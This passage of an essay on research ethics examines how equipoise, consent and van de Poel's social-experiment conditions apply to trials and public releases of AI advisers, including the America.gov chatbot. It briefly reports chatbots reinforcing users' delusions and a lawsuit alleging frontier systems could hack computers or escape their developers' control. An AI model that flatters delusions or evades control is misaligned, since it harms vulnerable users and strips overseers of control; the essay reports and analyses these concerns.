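Defenders of equipoise would not allow this trial. *The placebo effect*, a 1997 reply in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, lists the cases in which they do accept a placebo, such as when no standard treatment exists or the standard treatment has proved no better than a placebo. Otherwise, they think researchers should compare the new drug with an existing one, which is the comparison doctors want anyway.

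Miller and Brody answer that such a comparison can mislead. Depression comes and goes, and many patients improve on a placebo, so if the new drug does as well as the old one, either both worked or neither did. This problem arose in an NIH-sponsored trial of St. John's wort, a herbal remedy. PsychiatryOnline reported that neither the herb nor sertraline, a standard antidepressant, did significantly better than a placebo on the main depression scale, although sertraline beat both on another scale. Without the placebo group, the herb might have looked about as good as a proven drug.

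Miller and Brody would therefore allow a placebo trial if the question is valuable, the risks are not excessive, and participants consent and are carefully monitored. They also point out an inconsistency among defenders of equipoise. Suppose researchers leave depressed volunteers untreated for six weeks to scan their brains. Because this study doesn't test a treatment, defenders of equipoise judge it by a different standard, comparing the risk with the value of the knowledge, and might approve it. Yet the volunteers face about the same risk as the placebo group in a trial, who may at least get some relief from the placebo.

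This is a strong objection to using two standards, but the single standard that replaces them is hard to apply. Emanuel and colleagues used their seven requirements to condemn placebo trials of new drugs for chemotherapy nausea. Older drugs already worked fairly well, so the researchers saw no value in a comparison with a placebo and thought it caused needless vomiting. They added that the trials would have been unethical even if every patient had signed a form explaining all this. It isn't obvious why the same requirements should permit trials that leave depression untreated.

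Defenders of equipoise can sometimes reach Miller and Brody's conclusion for a different reason. *The Antidepressant Debate and Ethically Defensible Placebo-Controlled Trials* argues that experts are split over whether antidepressants work as drugs or mainly because their side effects raise patients' expectations. If so, equipoise permits a placebo, provided that it mimics the side effects.

### Veatch's informed volunteer

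The bioethicist Robert Veatch went further than Miller and Brody. In *The Irrelevance of Equipoise* (2007), he argued that only the participant's judgment of the options matters, and that even the participant doesn't have to be undecided. In his view, a trial needs consent that is adequately informed, free and unexploited.

The argument rests largely on the claim that medical facts don't settle which treatment is better for someone. Two chemotherapies might be equally likely to save a patient's life, but one causes hair loss and the other nausea. A bald man who hates nausea would clearly prefer the first, whatever the experts think. Conversely, experts may agree that one option is better while a patient with unusual but reasonable priorities finds the two about equal. Veatch sees no reason to keep that patient out of a trial.

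Other people might join despite a clear preference because they want researchers to find the answer. Suppose someone expects to be better off by an amount d with one option and could have it outside the trial. An evenly randomized trial gives that person a half chance of the other option, so joining leaves them worse off by d/2 on average. Volunteering makes sense if they value the contribution to knowledge at more than d/2. If the preferred option is available only in the trial, joining instead leaves them better off by d/2 on average. A clinic's AI adviser may be available only in the trial. General advice about money or schoolwork is more likely to be available outside it, because anyone who wants an AI system's opinion can usually get one from a free chatbot.

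Veatch's view also offers a way around Gifford's problem, that experts may come to agree before a trial has proved anything. The clinician who was 79% confident in the AI adviser could keep randomizing patients, but would have to tell them the early results. Veatch thinks informed consent requires this, since a patient who must choose now should use whatever evidence there is. He concedes that disclosing the results threatens the trial, because many patients will then choose the arm that is ahead. Those who still volunteer may also be unusual, which makes the results harder to apply to everyone else. Veatch replies that this is true of all trials, since cautious people already tend to refuse.

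### Whether consent gives enough protection

Defenders of equipoise reply that consent alone does not guarantee participants a minimum standard of treatment. Potential participants often know little about research and judge poorly whether joining would be good for them. The therapeutic misconception makes this worse. If many people believe that a trial's organizers have chosen what is best for them, their agreement to a worse option is weak evidence that they accept it. A rule that every arm must be acceptable to some competent experts protects participants even if they misunderstood the consent form.

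Veatch could answer that such people are not adequately informed, so his conditions exclude them. He also notes that doctors often act in ways that don't serve a patient's health, such as refusing to prescribe antibiotics to keep them effective for sicker people. But an ethics committee has to approve a trial before it knows who will misunderstand it, so in practice Veatch's view would require a much better consent process than most trials have. Without one, the defenders of a floor have the stronger case.

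The reply is less effective against Miller and Brody, who do limit risk, but their limit is vague. Of the seven requirements, only the one on risks and benefits restricts how much harm a willing participant can bear for the sake of knowledge, and they give no method for measuring the value of knowledge or weighing it against a person's health. They regard this as a matter of judgment, which is probably true, but two committees could judge the same trial very differently.

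Miller and Brody also concede that non-exploitation may not be enough. They suggest that a doctor who runs a trial may have to give participants as much medical benefit as the trial's design allows. This would bring back part of the doctor's duty, and they leave open how to bring it back without returning to equipoise.

### Advice on schoolwork, money, law and personal life

Fried and Freedman both based their rules on the doctor's duty to a patient, but there is no doctor when an AI adviser helps a student with algebra, a borrower with a budget, or a tenant with an eviction notice. A tenant's lawyer has a professional duty to the tenant, but the company that makes a legal chatbot usually has no comparable duty to its users, and neither does an economist who studies them.

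Non-exploitation applies to these trials with little change. Researchers can still waste people's time on a worthless question, hide a risk, or test a product on poor borrowers in order to sell it to rich ones. The fourth requirement needs some adapting, because the main harms are now a failed exam, a bad loan or a lost home.

Equipoise needs a new foundation if it is to apply at all. London's principle of equal concern is one. The political philosopher Douglas MacKay proposed another in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (randomized controlled trials), based on the duty of the government behind a trial rather than that of the person running it.

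### MacKay's policy equipoise

MacKay starts from the claim that governments owe their residents certain outcomes as a matter of justice, such as a decent education, safety or housing. To achieve each outcome it owes, a government must use the most effective proven policy that respects people's rights and that it could afford in the long run if it raised and spent money justly. MacKay calls this the best proven, morally and practically attainable and sustainable policy, or BPA policy.

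A government may therefore run or authorize a trial of such policies only if, for each arm, experts know that it is more effective than the BPA policy, reasonably disagree about whether it is, or have no evidence on the question. This is the principle of policy equipoise. It also applies to researchers who work with government money or permission, because they act on the government's behalf and may do only what the government could rightly authorize.

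Policy equipoise compares each arm of a trial with the best policy the institution could afford, which may not be in the trial. Suppose a public school district randomly assigns students to an AI tutor or to ordinary lessons. If experts disagree about which is better, the trial seems to meet Freedman's requirement. But if experts know that small-group tutoring by people works better than ordinary lessons, and the district could afford it, the trial violates policy equipoise because the students in ordinary lessons get less than the district owes them.

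MacKay applied the principle to a trial that didn't involve AI. New York City's Homebase program helps households at risk of homelessness with rent arrears, job searches and legal referrals. In 2010 the city had a research firm randomly assign 208 households to get this help and 207 to go without. Critics objected that the city was denying people a service that worked, but the city couldn't afford to serve everyone eligible, and the trial didn't increase the number it turned away.

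For MacKay, the answer depends on whether Homebase was the BPA policy, which he leaves open. He mentions that over 90% of the households it served stayed out of shelters for a year. As the Camden trial showed, such a figure is weak evidence without a control group. He also cites an earlier comparison in which shelter entries rose more slowly in six districts with Homebase than in six similar ones without it. This is better evidence, but the districts may have differed in other ways. Experts could therefore probably still disagree, so the trial would pass.

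Someone concerned with exploitation would also question whether households freely consented to the trial. Those that refused couldn't get Homebase services while it was enrolling people, so a family about to lose its home had little choice but to agree.

In response to Veatch, MacKay doubts that consent protects people well enough. He also argues that some policy trials don't need consent, because the risks are low or because the government has authority to change the policy without asking each resident. Something else has to protect people in those trials, and policy equipoise could do so. In a later paper, *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (2020), MacKay adds that when a government randomizes, it also distributes benefits among its residents, so randomization raises questions of fairness as well as evidence.

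Policy equipoise may be hard to apply. MacKay admits that people disagree about what justice requires, so they will also disagree about which policy is the BPA policy. *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine ...*, a paper on randomized trials, argues that clinical equipoise can have no counterpart in policy. It can also be unclear what counts as proof. 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programs, notes that a program may have worked in a small trial while it is still unclear whether it will work on a large scale. An AI tutor that succeeded in one well-staffed school could still be in equipoise for a whole district.

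### Which AI trials the two views judge differently

The table applies both views to invented trials. "Equipoise" includes policy equipoise where a government is involved, and "fair treatment" means the seven requirements as Miller and Brody use them.

| Trial | Equipoise | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Schools compare an AI tutor with ordinary lessons; experts disagree, no better affordable policy is known, and parents consent | Allowed | Allowed |
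| The same trial, but the district could afford a proven human tutoring program | Forbidden | Allowed if students lose little by taking part |
| A crisis line gives half its callers AI advice, though experts agree that its counselors are safer | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Researchers plant small errors in AI budgeting advice to see who notices | Unclear | Allowed if losses are small and volunteers know errors are possible |
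| A welfare agency tests AI advice on claimants without asking them; experts disagree | Sometimes allowed | Allowed only if there is a good reason to waive consent |
| A company tests a relationship chatbot on its own users | Policy equipoise doesn't apply | Allowed with consent, review and low risk |

The two views lead to the same conclusion about the crisis line because the possible harm is grave, and even Veatch would doubt that a person in crisis can give adequate consent. Both also rule out a trial too badly designed for anyone to learn from it.

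The budgeting trial resembles studies that infect healthy volunteers with a mild disease, which Miller and Brody accept if the volunteers consent and researchers monitor them carefully. No expert thinks planted errors are good for a borrower, so if the errors count as advice, the trial violates equipoise. If they count as a research procedure, like a blood draw, defenders of equipoise could allow them within a limit on risk. Miller and Brody complained about this inconsistency, in which the borrower loses the same money but the verdict depends on how the errors are classified.

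In a harder case, a public legal aid office can afford lawyers for only a third of the tenants facing eviction, and wants to assign the rest by lot to an AI adviser or the usual leaflet. If justice requires a lawyer for everyone, both arms fall short and the trial wrongs the tenants. MacKay thinks such a trial can still be permissible on balance if there is no other way to get good evidence, nobody gets something known to be worse than they would have had anyway, lawyers for everyone are unlikely soon, and the office will probably adopt the adviser if it works. The office must also lack the power and money to provide the lawyers itself. Miller and Brody would probably approve the trial too, if the tenants consented, since it leaves nobody worse off than before. But they would have no reason to say that it wrongs anyone, whereas MacKay would say that the tenants still have a legitimate complaint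 against the government.

MacKay's principle covers trials that governments run, authorize or fund, so it doesn't apply to the company's relationship chatbot. It's also unclear which experts would have to disagree. Debt counselors have expertise in debt, but no profession can say whether a particular person should leave a marriage or move home to care for a parent. Veatch's claim that the better option depends on the person's own values is most convincing here. An ethics committee that wanted to set a minimum standard would have to base it on harms almost everyone recognizes, such as those caused by advising someone to stay with a violent partner.

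## The view that releasing AI to the public is already an experiment

Some philosophers and critics of the AI industry think that releasing a chatbot to the public is itself an experiment, with the public as its subjects. They think the rules described so far are wrong to treat a release as selling a product. Under those rules, nobody has to ask whether experts disagree about the chatbot or whether its users gave informed consent. If a company tests a relationship chatbot on its users in a study, somebody could at least review the study, but more often a company simply releases its chatbot to anyone who wants it.

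### An idea from engineering ethics

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, traces the idea to Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They described engineering as a form of social experimentation because nobody can fully predict what a new technology will do once people live with it, and concluded that engineers need the informed consent of the people affected. When it is impossible to identify everyone affected, Martin and Schinzinger would accept consent on their behalf from a group that represents people with similar interests and similar exposure to the risk, provided that the information a rational person would need is widely shared in understandable form.

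*Society as a Laboratory* (1994), by the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer, makes a related argument about "real-world experiments" and concentrates on how unpredictable the risks of new technologies are. In 2007 a European expert group warned of serious ethical problems if citizens were routinely becoming subjects "in experiments which are not called by name."

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, turned the idea into a set of conditions. He calls a technology experimental if people have not yet used it enough to judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, a pair of internet-connected spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. He admits the line is hard to draw. For example, engineers have learned a lot about running reactors from more than fifty years of nuclear power, but very little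 about storing waste safely for 10,000 years.

Experimental technologies lead to what David Collingridge called the control dilemma. Early on, a society can easily change a technology but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. Most proposals for escaping the dilemma rely on predicting the effects sooner. Van de Poel thinks surprises will happen anyway, so he would introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust.

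He doesn't think informed consent can govern this process. The risks of a drug fall mostly on the person who takes it, but an explosion at a chemical plant harms the neighbors who objected along with those who agreed. As the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had pointed out, requiring everyone's consent would therefore give each person a veto, however large the benefit to the rest. Martin and Schinzinger's proposal to ask a representative group instead may not avoid this problem, since they never said whether the group must be unanimous. The information a rational person would need in order to decide may also not yet exist.

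Van de Poel therefore went back to the principles behind consent. He sorted the articles of the Common Rule and two international codes, the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, under four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respect for autonomy, and justice. These are close to the Belmont principles, but with beneficence split into avoiding harm and doing good. He then rewrote the articles to apply to technologies instead of medical studies, producing 16 conditions.

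### A health chatbot under the 16 conditions

Suppose a company tests a chatbot only on written medical questions, then releases it free to the whole public on one day. Many users ask it about symptoms, drugs and test results.

Seven of the conditions come from the principle of avoiding harm.

1. No other reasonable way of learning about the risks and benefits remains. The chatbot fails this one, because the company could have run a trial with volunteers before the release.
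2. Someone monitors the data and the risks while respecting privacy. The company can read the conversations, but they rarely show whether the user later ended up in hospital. To find out, it would need medical records that many users would rather keep private.
3. The people in charge can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to. The company can switch the chatbot off in minutes. It may be much less willing to if the chatbot is popular.
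4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable. The company could have the chatbot send anyone with chest pain to an emergency room and decline to give drug doses. Such safeguards are not fully reliable, especially in very long conversations.
5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. Releasing the chatbot to everyone on one day clearly fails.
6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in. This depends on what others do. If hospitals and insurers build their own services on the chatbot, replacing it becomes expensive.
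7. They avoid undermining resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with surprises. If health services close their nurse phone lines because callers have switched to the chatbot, a serious fault in it will do more damage.

The next two concern doing good, although the second is also about responsibility.

8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. The chatbot passes easily, since many people have no doctor they can ask.
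9. Responsibility for running, monitoring, adapting and stopping the experiment is clear. The company is responsible for the model, but other firms may put it in their own apps, and it may be unclear which of them has to act on a report of harm.

Four more replace informed consent.

10. The subjects have information about the experiment. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is not enough, because it doesn't tell users that nobody has measured what the advice does to people's health.
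11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment. In the United States a general-purpose chatbot usually needs no such approval.
12. The subjects can influence how the experiment is set up, run and stopped. A button for rating answers gives users very little influence.
13. The subjects can withdraw. A user can close the app, but a patient whose clinic relies on the same chatbot may have no way to avoid it.

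The last three come from justice.

14. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit from it. People who can't afford a doctor may benefit most from the chatbot, but they are also the least able to check its advice. Children and people in a mental health crisis need protections that are hard to provide if the company doesn't know who they are.
15. The hazards and benefits are fairly distributed. The company gets revenue from every user, including those the advice harms.
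16. Harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, the victims get compensation. Nobody can reverse a cancer diagnosis that came a year late, and a patient who sues would have to show that the chatbot caused the delay.

The company could easily fix several of these failures by starting with a few thousand informed volunteers and growing from there, but democratic approval would require a public body willing to decide. Failing a condition doesn't settle whether the release is ethical, because Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), an otherwise sympathetic post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that this leaves open which conditions matter most. It also doubts that the approach is practical for digital products, because societies have mostly let the market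 decide which of those are acceptable.

For anyone interested in trials, a more serious gap is that none of Van de Poel's conditions requires a control group. He expects people to learn by trial and error instead of by testing hypotheses. He also dropped the usual requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because with a new technology nobody knows either well enough to compare them. A company could therefore meet all 16 conditions and still not know whether its chatbot made people healthier. Monitoring alone could mislead it, as it could have misled the organizers of the Camden program.

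### Critics who call AI an experiment

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, calls generative AI an extreme case of "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation" in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Many software companies now keep their products in a permanent test version and watch in real time how people use them, a business model that depends on having a population to test on. Taylor's other examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and African phone companies that offer their customers as test subjects to firms with new financial technology.

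Taylor worries mainly about social harms. Lawyers have filed AI-drafted briefs that cite invented cases, and subtle false information makes it harder for people to agree on basic facts. Regulators often leave individuals responsible for using AI safely, although Taylor sees those individuals as the subjects of "an experiment being conducted across society."

Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* journalist, told a Harvard Law School panel that chatbots amount to a "global psychological experiment on human beings." She was talking mostly about emotional attachment and people who spend hours a day with a chatbot that reinforces their delusions. Hill had also let ChatGPT make all her decisions for a week. The decisions were generally good, but so conventional that she felt ChatGPT was "flattening me out." Because no single piece of advice is harmful, a trial could miss this effect if researchers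 measured whether each person's decisions turned out well but not whether everyone's decisions were becoming alike.

In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that the companies' most advanced systems are "black boxes" that they neither fully understand nor reliably control, so they cannot protect the public from them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post, the plaintiffs name five unlawful practices: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other computers or can escape their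 developers' control. Experimenting on people without their consent is not among the five. The suit therefore supports the claim that nobody knows what these systems will do, but it is not a good example of the wider argument that releasing them is an experiment on the public. No court had ruled on the allegations when the post appeared.

### America.gov and the four premises

The White House launched a chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026, and promised "simple answers only from official government sources," according to Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. The same day, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 health questions and found that it got some things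 right and others wrong.

It is unclear what testing the government did before the launch. The chatbot's first answers contradicted President Trump on subjects such as the 2020 election. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the site was censored within hours. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot stopped answering some political questions but kept correcting other claims by Trump, and mentions speculation that the administration had interfered.

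To call a release like this an experiment without consent, a critic needs four premises:

1. Nobody knows what effects the AI will have.
2. The release exposes people to those effects.
3. Somebody learns from what happens.
4. The people exposed have not consented.

How much anyone can know about AI's effects before its release depends on the effect. Doctors can grade a chatbot's health answers before release as easily as Gounder did afterward. If nobody knows how accurate the answers are, that is probably because nobody checked, which violates van de Poel's first condition, and not because the technology is new. What people will do with the answers is much harder to learn in advance. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) argues that laboratory tests may cover only the abilities researchers already know about, may not predict how a model performs in ordinary use, and can't measure social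 effects such as lost jobs. He adds that a larger model may do things its smaller predecessors could not, though researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. It is therefore plausible that nobody knows how a release will affect people's behavior or society as a whole, and experience with one model may not settle the question for the next.

The second premise is hard to deny. Hill spoke of hundreds of millions of chatbot users, and chatbots also affect people who don't use them, such as a judge who receives a brief full of invented cases or a child whose parent follows bad advice about a fever.

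The third premise is the weakest. The staff of America.gov may see what people ask, but they can't tell from that whether anyone's health improved, and they have no control group. Private companies learn plenty about what keeps people using a product, which is different from learning whether it improves their health, and they may keep what they learn to themselves. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls that social media companies began to give outside researchers access to internal data around 2017. No US law required this, so the companies could withdraw access at any time. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning, sees many parallels with generative AI. Mollen similarly worries that AI research has moved from universities to companies, which choose the questions and may have commercial reasons not to share the answers.

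If nobody learns anything useful from a release, it is not much of an experiment, but that doesn't make it more acceptable, because people bear the risks without producing knowledge that could help others. A study like that would fail the first requirement set by Emanuel and colleagues, social or scientific value. The critics would be more accurate to say that an ordinary release has the risks of an experiment and few of its benefits.

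The usual reply to the fourth premise is that people choose to use the product. Nobody has to open America.gov, and it calls itself a chatbot, which tells people roughly what they are getting. At the Harvard Law School panel, Jordi Weinstock, an adviser to the school's Institute for Rebooting Social Media, compared chatbots to Pet Rocks, a 1970s fad. Someone may fall in love with a chatbot, but it is still a consumer product. Weinstock wanted companies to be legally liable for harm from chatbots, as they are for harm from other products, but didn't call for them to get users' consent as they would for an experiment.

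The reply that users chose the product is a good one when an adult asks for a recipe, since they can taste a bad meal. It is weaker for health advice, because users often can't recognize a bad diagnosis. Choosing a product shows that the user acted voluntarily, but not that they were informed or understood the risks.

Some users don't choose to use AI. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) announces a suit on behalf of American students and parents, who want a court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products. Taylor notes that companies are building generative AI into basic software that people would find hard to avoid. America.gov could become hard to avoid too, since Trump presented it as a replacement for searching tens of thousands of government websites. And the judge and the child didn't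 use anything, so a user's choice can't count as theirs.

### Objections to the word "experiment"

Even if all four premises were true, some philosophers would object to calling a release an experiment. One objection is that nobody can control a release from outside, as an experimenter controls a laboratory study. The experimenter can hold the thing under study steady, change one condition and stop at any time. A new technology works only together with laws, institutions and the habits of its users, and the people in this system can change it for reasons of their own. If the developers also keep redesigning the technology, it becomes unclear what anyone has learned, or about what. These critics conclude that rules such as informed consent, which were written for controlled experiments, may not apply to releases.

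America.gov illustrates the point about redesign, because answers collected on its first morning are poor evidence about the chatbot people were using two days later. But the objection is more convincing for an electricity grid than for a chatbot, whose maker can withdraw it overnight, limit it to one region or give two versions to users at random. The objection also partly supports the critics, because people need more protection from a technology if nobody can control what it does. Van de Poel had already accepted that these experiments have no clearly identifiable experimenter, and his condition about responsibility is meant to deal with that.

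Mollen notes that several writers, including Hansson, complain that the word "experiment" is now used so broadly that it has no analytical value. History gives them some support. The philosopher John Dewey described the formation of states as experimental, and the sociologist Robert Park called the city a social laboratory. If everything with an uncertain outcome is an experiment, then getting married is one too, and the word no longer distinguishes activities that need special rules. Van de Poel can reply that he means only technologies with little practical experience behind them, but this narrower definition still covers most new apps.

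The philosopher Martin Peterson considers the label essentially irrelevant, again according to Mollen. One could develop this objection by noting that a dangerous product is no better or worse for being called a service or an experiment. We can ask all the important questions about a chatbot without the label, such as how likely the advice is to hurt someone, whether the user understands the risk, and who pays for the harm.

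This seems right about the morality of a single release, but the label "experiment" is still useful because it draws attention to an inconsistency. In the clinic network example, a university needs an ethics committee's approval to run a trial of the software, but installing the same software everywhere requires no such approval. *Philosophical Disquisitions* makes a similar comparison between the iPhone, which Apple simply launched, and a cancer drug, which would have needed years of trials. Someone who dislikes the label still has to explain why the larger group should get less protection, though it could also be that the university's rules are too strict.

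Mollen avoids the dispute by setting aside the idea that introducing a technology with uncertain effects is an experiment. He writes instead about research in real-world settings, where somebody deliberately uses an ordinary setting to find something out. His examples include a New York City schools lab that tested whether language models could help teachers plan lessons, and a US Defense Department test of five models for tasks such as finding internal information faster. Such research often has no control group or hypothesis, because the organizers mainly want to make the system work in a particular place. A randomized trial is a more demanding form of this research.

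The distinction makes it easier to say who owes what to whom. Someone who sets out to learn from people has chosen to use them for that purpose, and can reasonably be asked to inform them, protect them and share the results. Those duties are harder to assign when a technology merely spreads. Most companies that release chatbots fall in between, since they both sell a service and study how people use it. Mollen objects that the rules depend too much on who does the studying, so in a joint project the company can collect whatever data the university could not.

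Mollen also questions how much early monitoring would help. Van de Poel expects small, closely watched introductions to reveal problems while they are still easy to fix. But engineers can't correct one bad answer in a language model the way they would replace a faulty part in a toaster, and an organization that only pays for access to a model can't change it at all. The people who run America.gov very quickly stopped it from answering certain questions, but correcting any wrong answers to those questions could take much longer.

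### Two opposite conclusions

Some people who see AI as an experiment on the public want to stop it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, arguing that the consequences were unknowable and might be disastrous. No pause followed, as Mollen recounts. Public Citizen and its fellow plaintiffs reach a similar conclusion from their claim about control. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

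Others conclude that the experiment should be run properly. Van de Poel thinks new technology will bring surprises however carefully people prepare, so the choice is between experimenting by accident and experimenting deliberately and responsibly. Taylor wants regulators to count digital testing as experimentation so that they can examine and control it. Mollen points to the European Union's AI Act as one model. For real-world tests of high-risk systems outside special regulatory programs, the act requires informed consent, extra protection for vulnerable people, the removal of personal data when someone withdraws consent, and a registered plan stating the test's goals and duration. He warns that people can come to treat such rules as a formality, and that consent is hard to get when researchers can't identify everyone a system affects.

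Both conclusions have problems. A ban justified only by a lack of knowledge could last forever, because some of that knowledge can come only from use. But no ethics committee would let researchers expose the whole public to something to find out how dangerous it is.

Which conclusion is better depends on the kind of harm, and van de Poel's conditions on containment and reversibility are a reasonable guide. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one failure might kill people far from any test. Monitoring couldn't undo those deaths, so there is a case for restricting release. Bad advice about a rash usually affects one person, and a doctor can often correct the harm. Most of America.gov's health answers are closer to this second case, though advice against a vaccine could also endanger other people. The government could have offered the chatbot first to a few thousand volunteers,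 told them what was still unknown about it, and randomly assigned half of them to keep using the old agency websites.

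## The view that a trial is better than an untested rollout

A randomized trial of America.gov would have taught the government more than releasing the chatbot to the whole country in a day, but the government might well have faced more criticism for experimenting on people. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, thinks this reaction is a mistake and calls it the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, a 2015 law review article. People with this illusion are more suspicious of assigning two options at random to compare them than of imposing one of them, untested, on everyone.

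### Meyer's argument

One of Meyer's examples is a chief executive who suspects that some employees save too little for retirement. The company already sends everyone a letter about its savings plan, and the executive wonders whether people would save more if the letter also told them what colleagues their age were saving. If everyone gets the new letter, nobody will know what effect it had, because savings might rise or fall for many other reasons. Sending it to a random half would answer the question, but only if employees didn't know about the comparison, since knowing could change their behavior.

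Few people would think the executive needed consent to send everyone the old letter, or to send everyone the new one. The comparison gives each employee one of those same two letters. Meyer concludes that if neither letter wrongs employees when everyone gets it, neither wrongs them when only half get it, and the company also learns which is better. Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris made the same case in a 2015 newspaper article, *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, arguing that people notice the "risk, uncertainty and power asymmetries" of a test but ignore them when a company imposes one option.

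Pearson, an education company, randomly gave schools one of three versions of its software for teaching mathematics and computer science. Two showed students encouraging messages as they worked, and the third showed none, like the existing software. Critics condemned the company when the press reported the test. Yet Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) write in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that they know of nobody who had objected to the old software, and they doubt that anyone would have minded if every student had got the messages. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so by that measure Pearson could easily have made its software worse by adding the messages for everyone without a test.

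The argument covers fewer experiments than the newspaper headline suggests. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene, 2018), Meyer defends experiments without consent if they meet three conditions. The experiment must add no more than minimal risk to what customers already face. It must test a practice on the people it affects, so that those who bear the risk can benefit from the results. There must also be a real obstacle to getting consent, such as when asking would spoil the data.

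A casino experiment from the same chapter shows why it matters who benefits. Gary Loveman, an economist who ran Caesars Entertainment, put two groups of otherwise identical slot machines on the casino floor. One group kept 5% of the money players put in, and the other kept 7%. Players used both equally often, so the company set all its machines to 7%. Meyer doesn't say the experiment was wrong, but the company learned from it how much more it could take from its customers. An AI company could run a similar test to learn which style of advice keeps people subscribed, and it couldn't defend that test by saying its users would benefit from the results.

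Ryan Calo, a law professor, objected that outsiders can't tell good tests from bad ones if companies give no notice of them. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, a 2015 blog post that answers several critics, Meyer replies that the newspaper article took no position on who should decide. Meyer thinks independent people should review such experiments in advance and researchers should tell the subjects afterward. A company that gets bad results and keeps the practice may also have to publish those results, so that customers can decide whether to stay.

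### The duty to learn from care

Some bioethicists go further and hold that hospitals have a duty to learn from the care they give. In 2013 Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues proposed an ethical framework for learning health systems, which build research into everyday care so that they can keep improving. They reject the sharp line that the Belmont Report drew between research and practice. Ordinary care includes many treatments that nobody has properly compared, and a careful study of two of them may add almost no risk. Rules that follow the Belmont line are nevertheless based on the assumption that research is riskier for patients than ordinary care.

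Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who had drafted the Belmont Report, co-wrote the framework. In a 2010 speech that Meyer recommends, he argued that the distinction had led to too much protection for research subjects and too little for patients.

The framework has seven obligations. Five are fairly familiar: to respect patients' rights and dignity, to respect clinicians' judgment, to give each patient the best care, to avoid burdens unrelated to care, and to reduce health inequalities. The other two depart from traditional research ethics. Clinicians and institutions must take active steps to learn from the care they provide, and patients must contribute to that learning because they benefit from what was learned from earlier patients. Patients don't have to join every study. They might be obliged to let their records be used, for example, but could still refuse a trial of a risky new device.

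Under this framework, the director of the clinic network would fail in a duty by installing the AI adviser in all 20 clinics without measuring its effects, even though no regulation requires it. The duty to learn fits that network well, because many patients return to the same clinics and clinicians remain free to ignore the adviser. It is harder to apply to a company that keeps its results secret. If patients owe something because they benefit from what others contributed, they owe less to an institution that doesn't share what it learns. The duty to give each patient the best care also limits what a hospital can test, since it would rule out assigning people to an option clinicians know is worse. In practice, a learning health system would therefore need something like equipoise.

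### An example with a million people

Suppose a million people each need advice once, and 10% of them would make a serious error without AI. An AI adviser has a 60% chance of cutting the error rate to 9% and a 40% chance of raising it to 11.5%. The expected change is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0 percentage points, so on average releasing the adviser is no better or worse than withholding it. But releasing it to everyone has a 60% chance of preventing 10,000 errors and a 40% chance of causing 15,000.

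A trial helps because the decision to release can depend on what it finds. Suppose researchers enroll 40,000 people, give the AI advice to half of them, and correctly identify whether it helps. They release it to the other 960,000 people only if it does. There is a 60% chance that the AI helps, in which case the release prevents 1% of 960,000, or 9,600 errors. The expected benefit is therefore 0.6 × 9,600 = 5,760 errors prevented. The 20,000 people who got the AI during the trial don't change this total, because the expected effect on them is zero.

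| Choice | Errors if the AI helps | Errors if the AI harms | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI back | No change | No change | No change |
| Release it to everyone | 10,000 fewer | 15,000 more | No change |
| Run a trial, then release it only if it helps | 9,800 fewer | 300 more | 5,760 fewer |

The trial is a good idea even for someone who is fairly sure the AI helps. If the AI does help, the 20,000 people in the control arm miss out on its benefit, which means 200 errors. If it does harm, the trial protects 980,000 people from it and avoids 14,700 errors. Releasing the AI immediately is better only if the chance that it helps is above about 98.7%.

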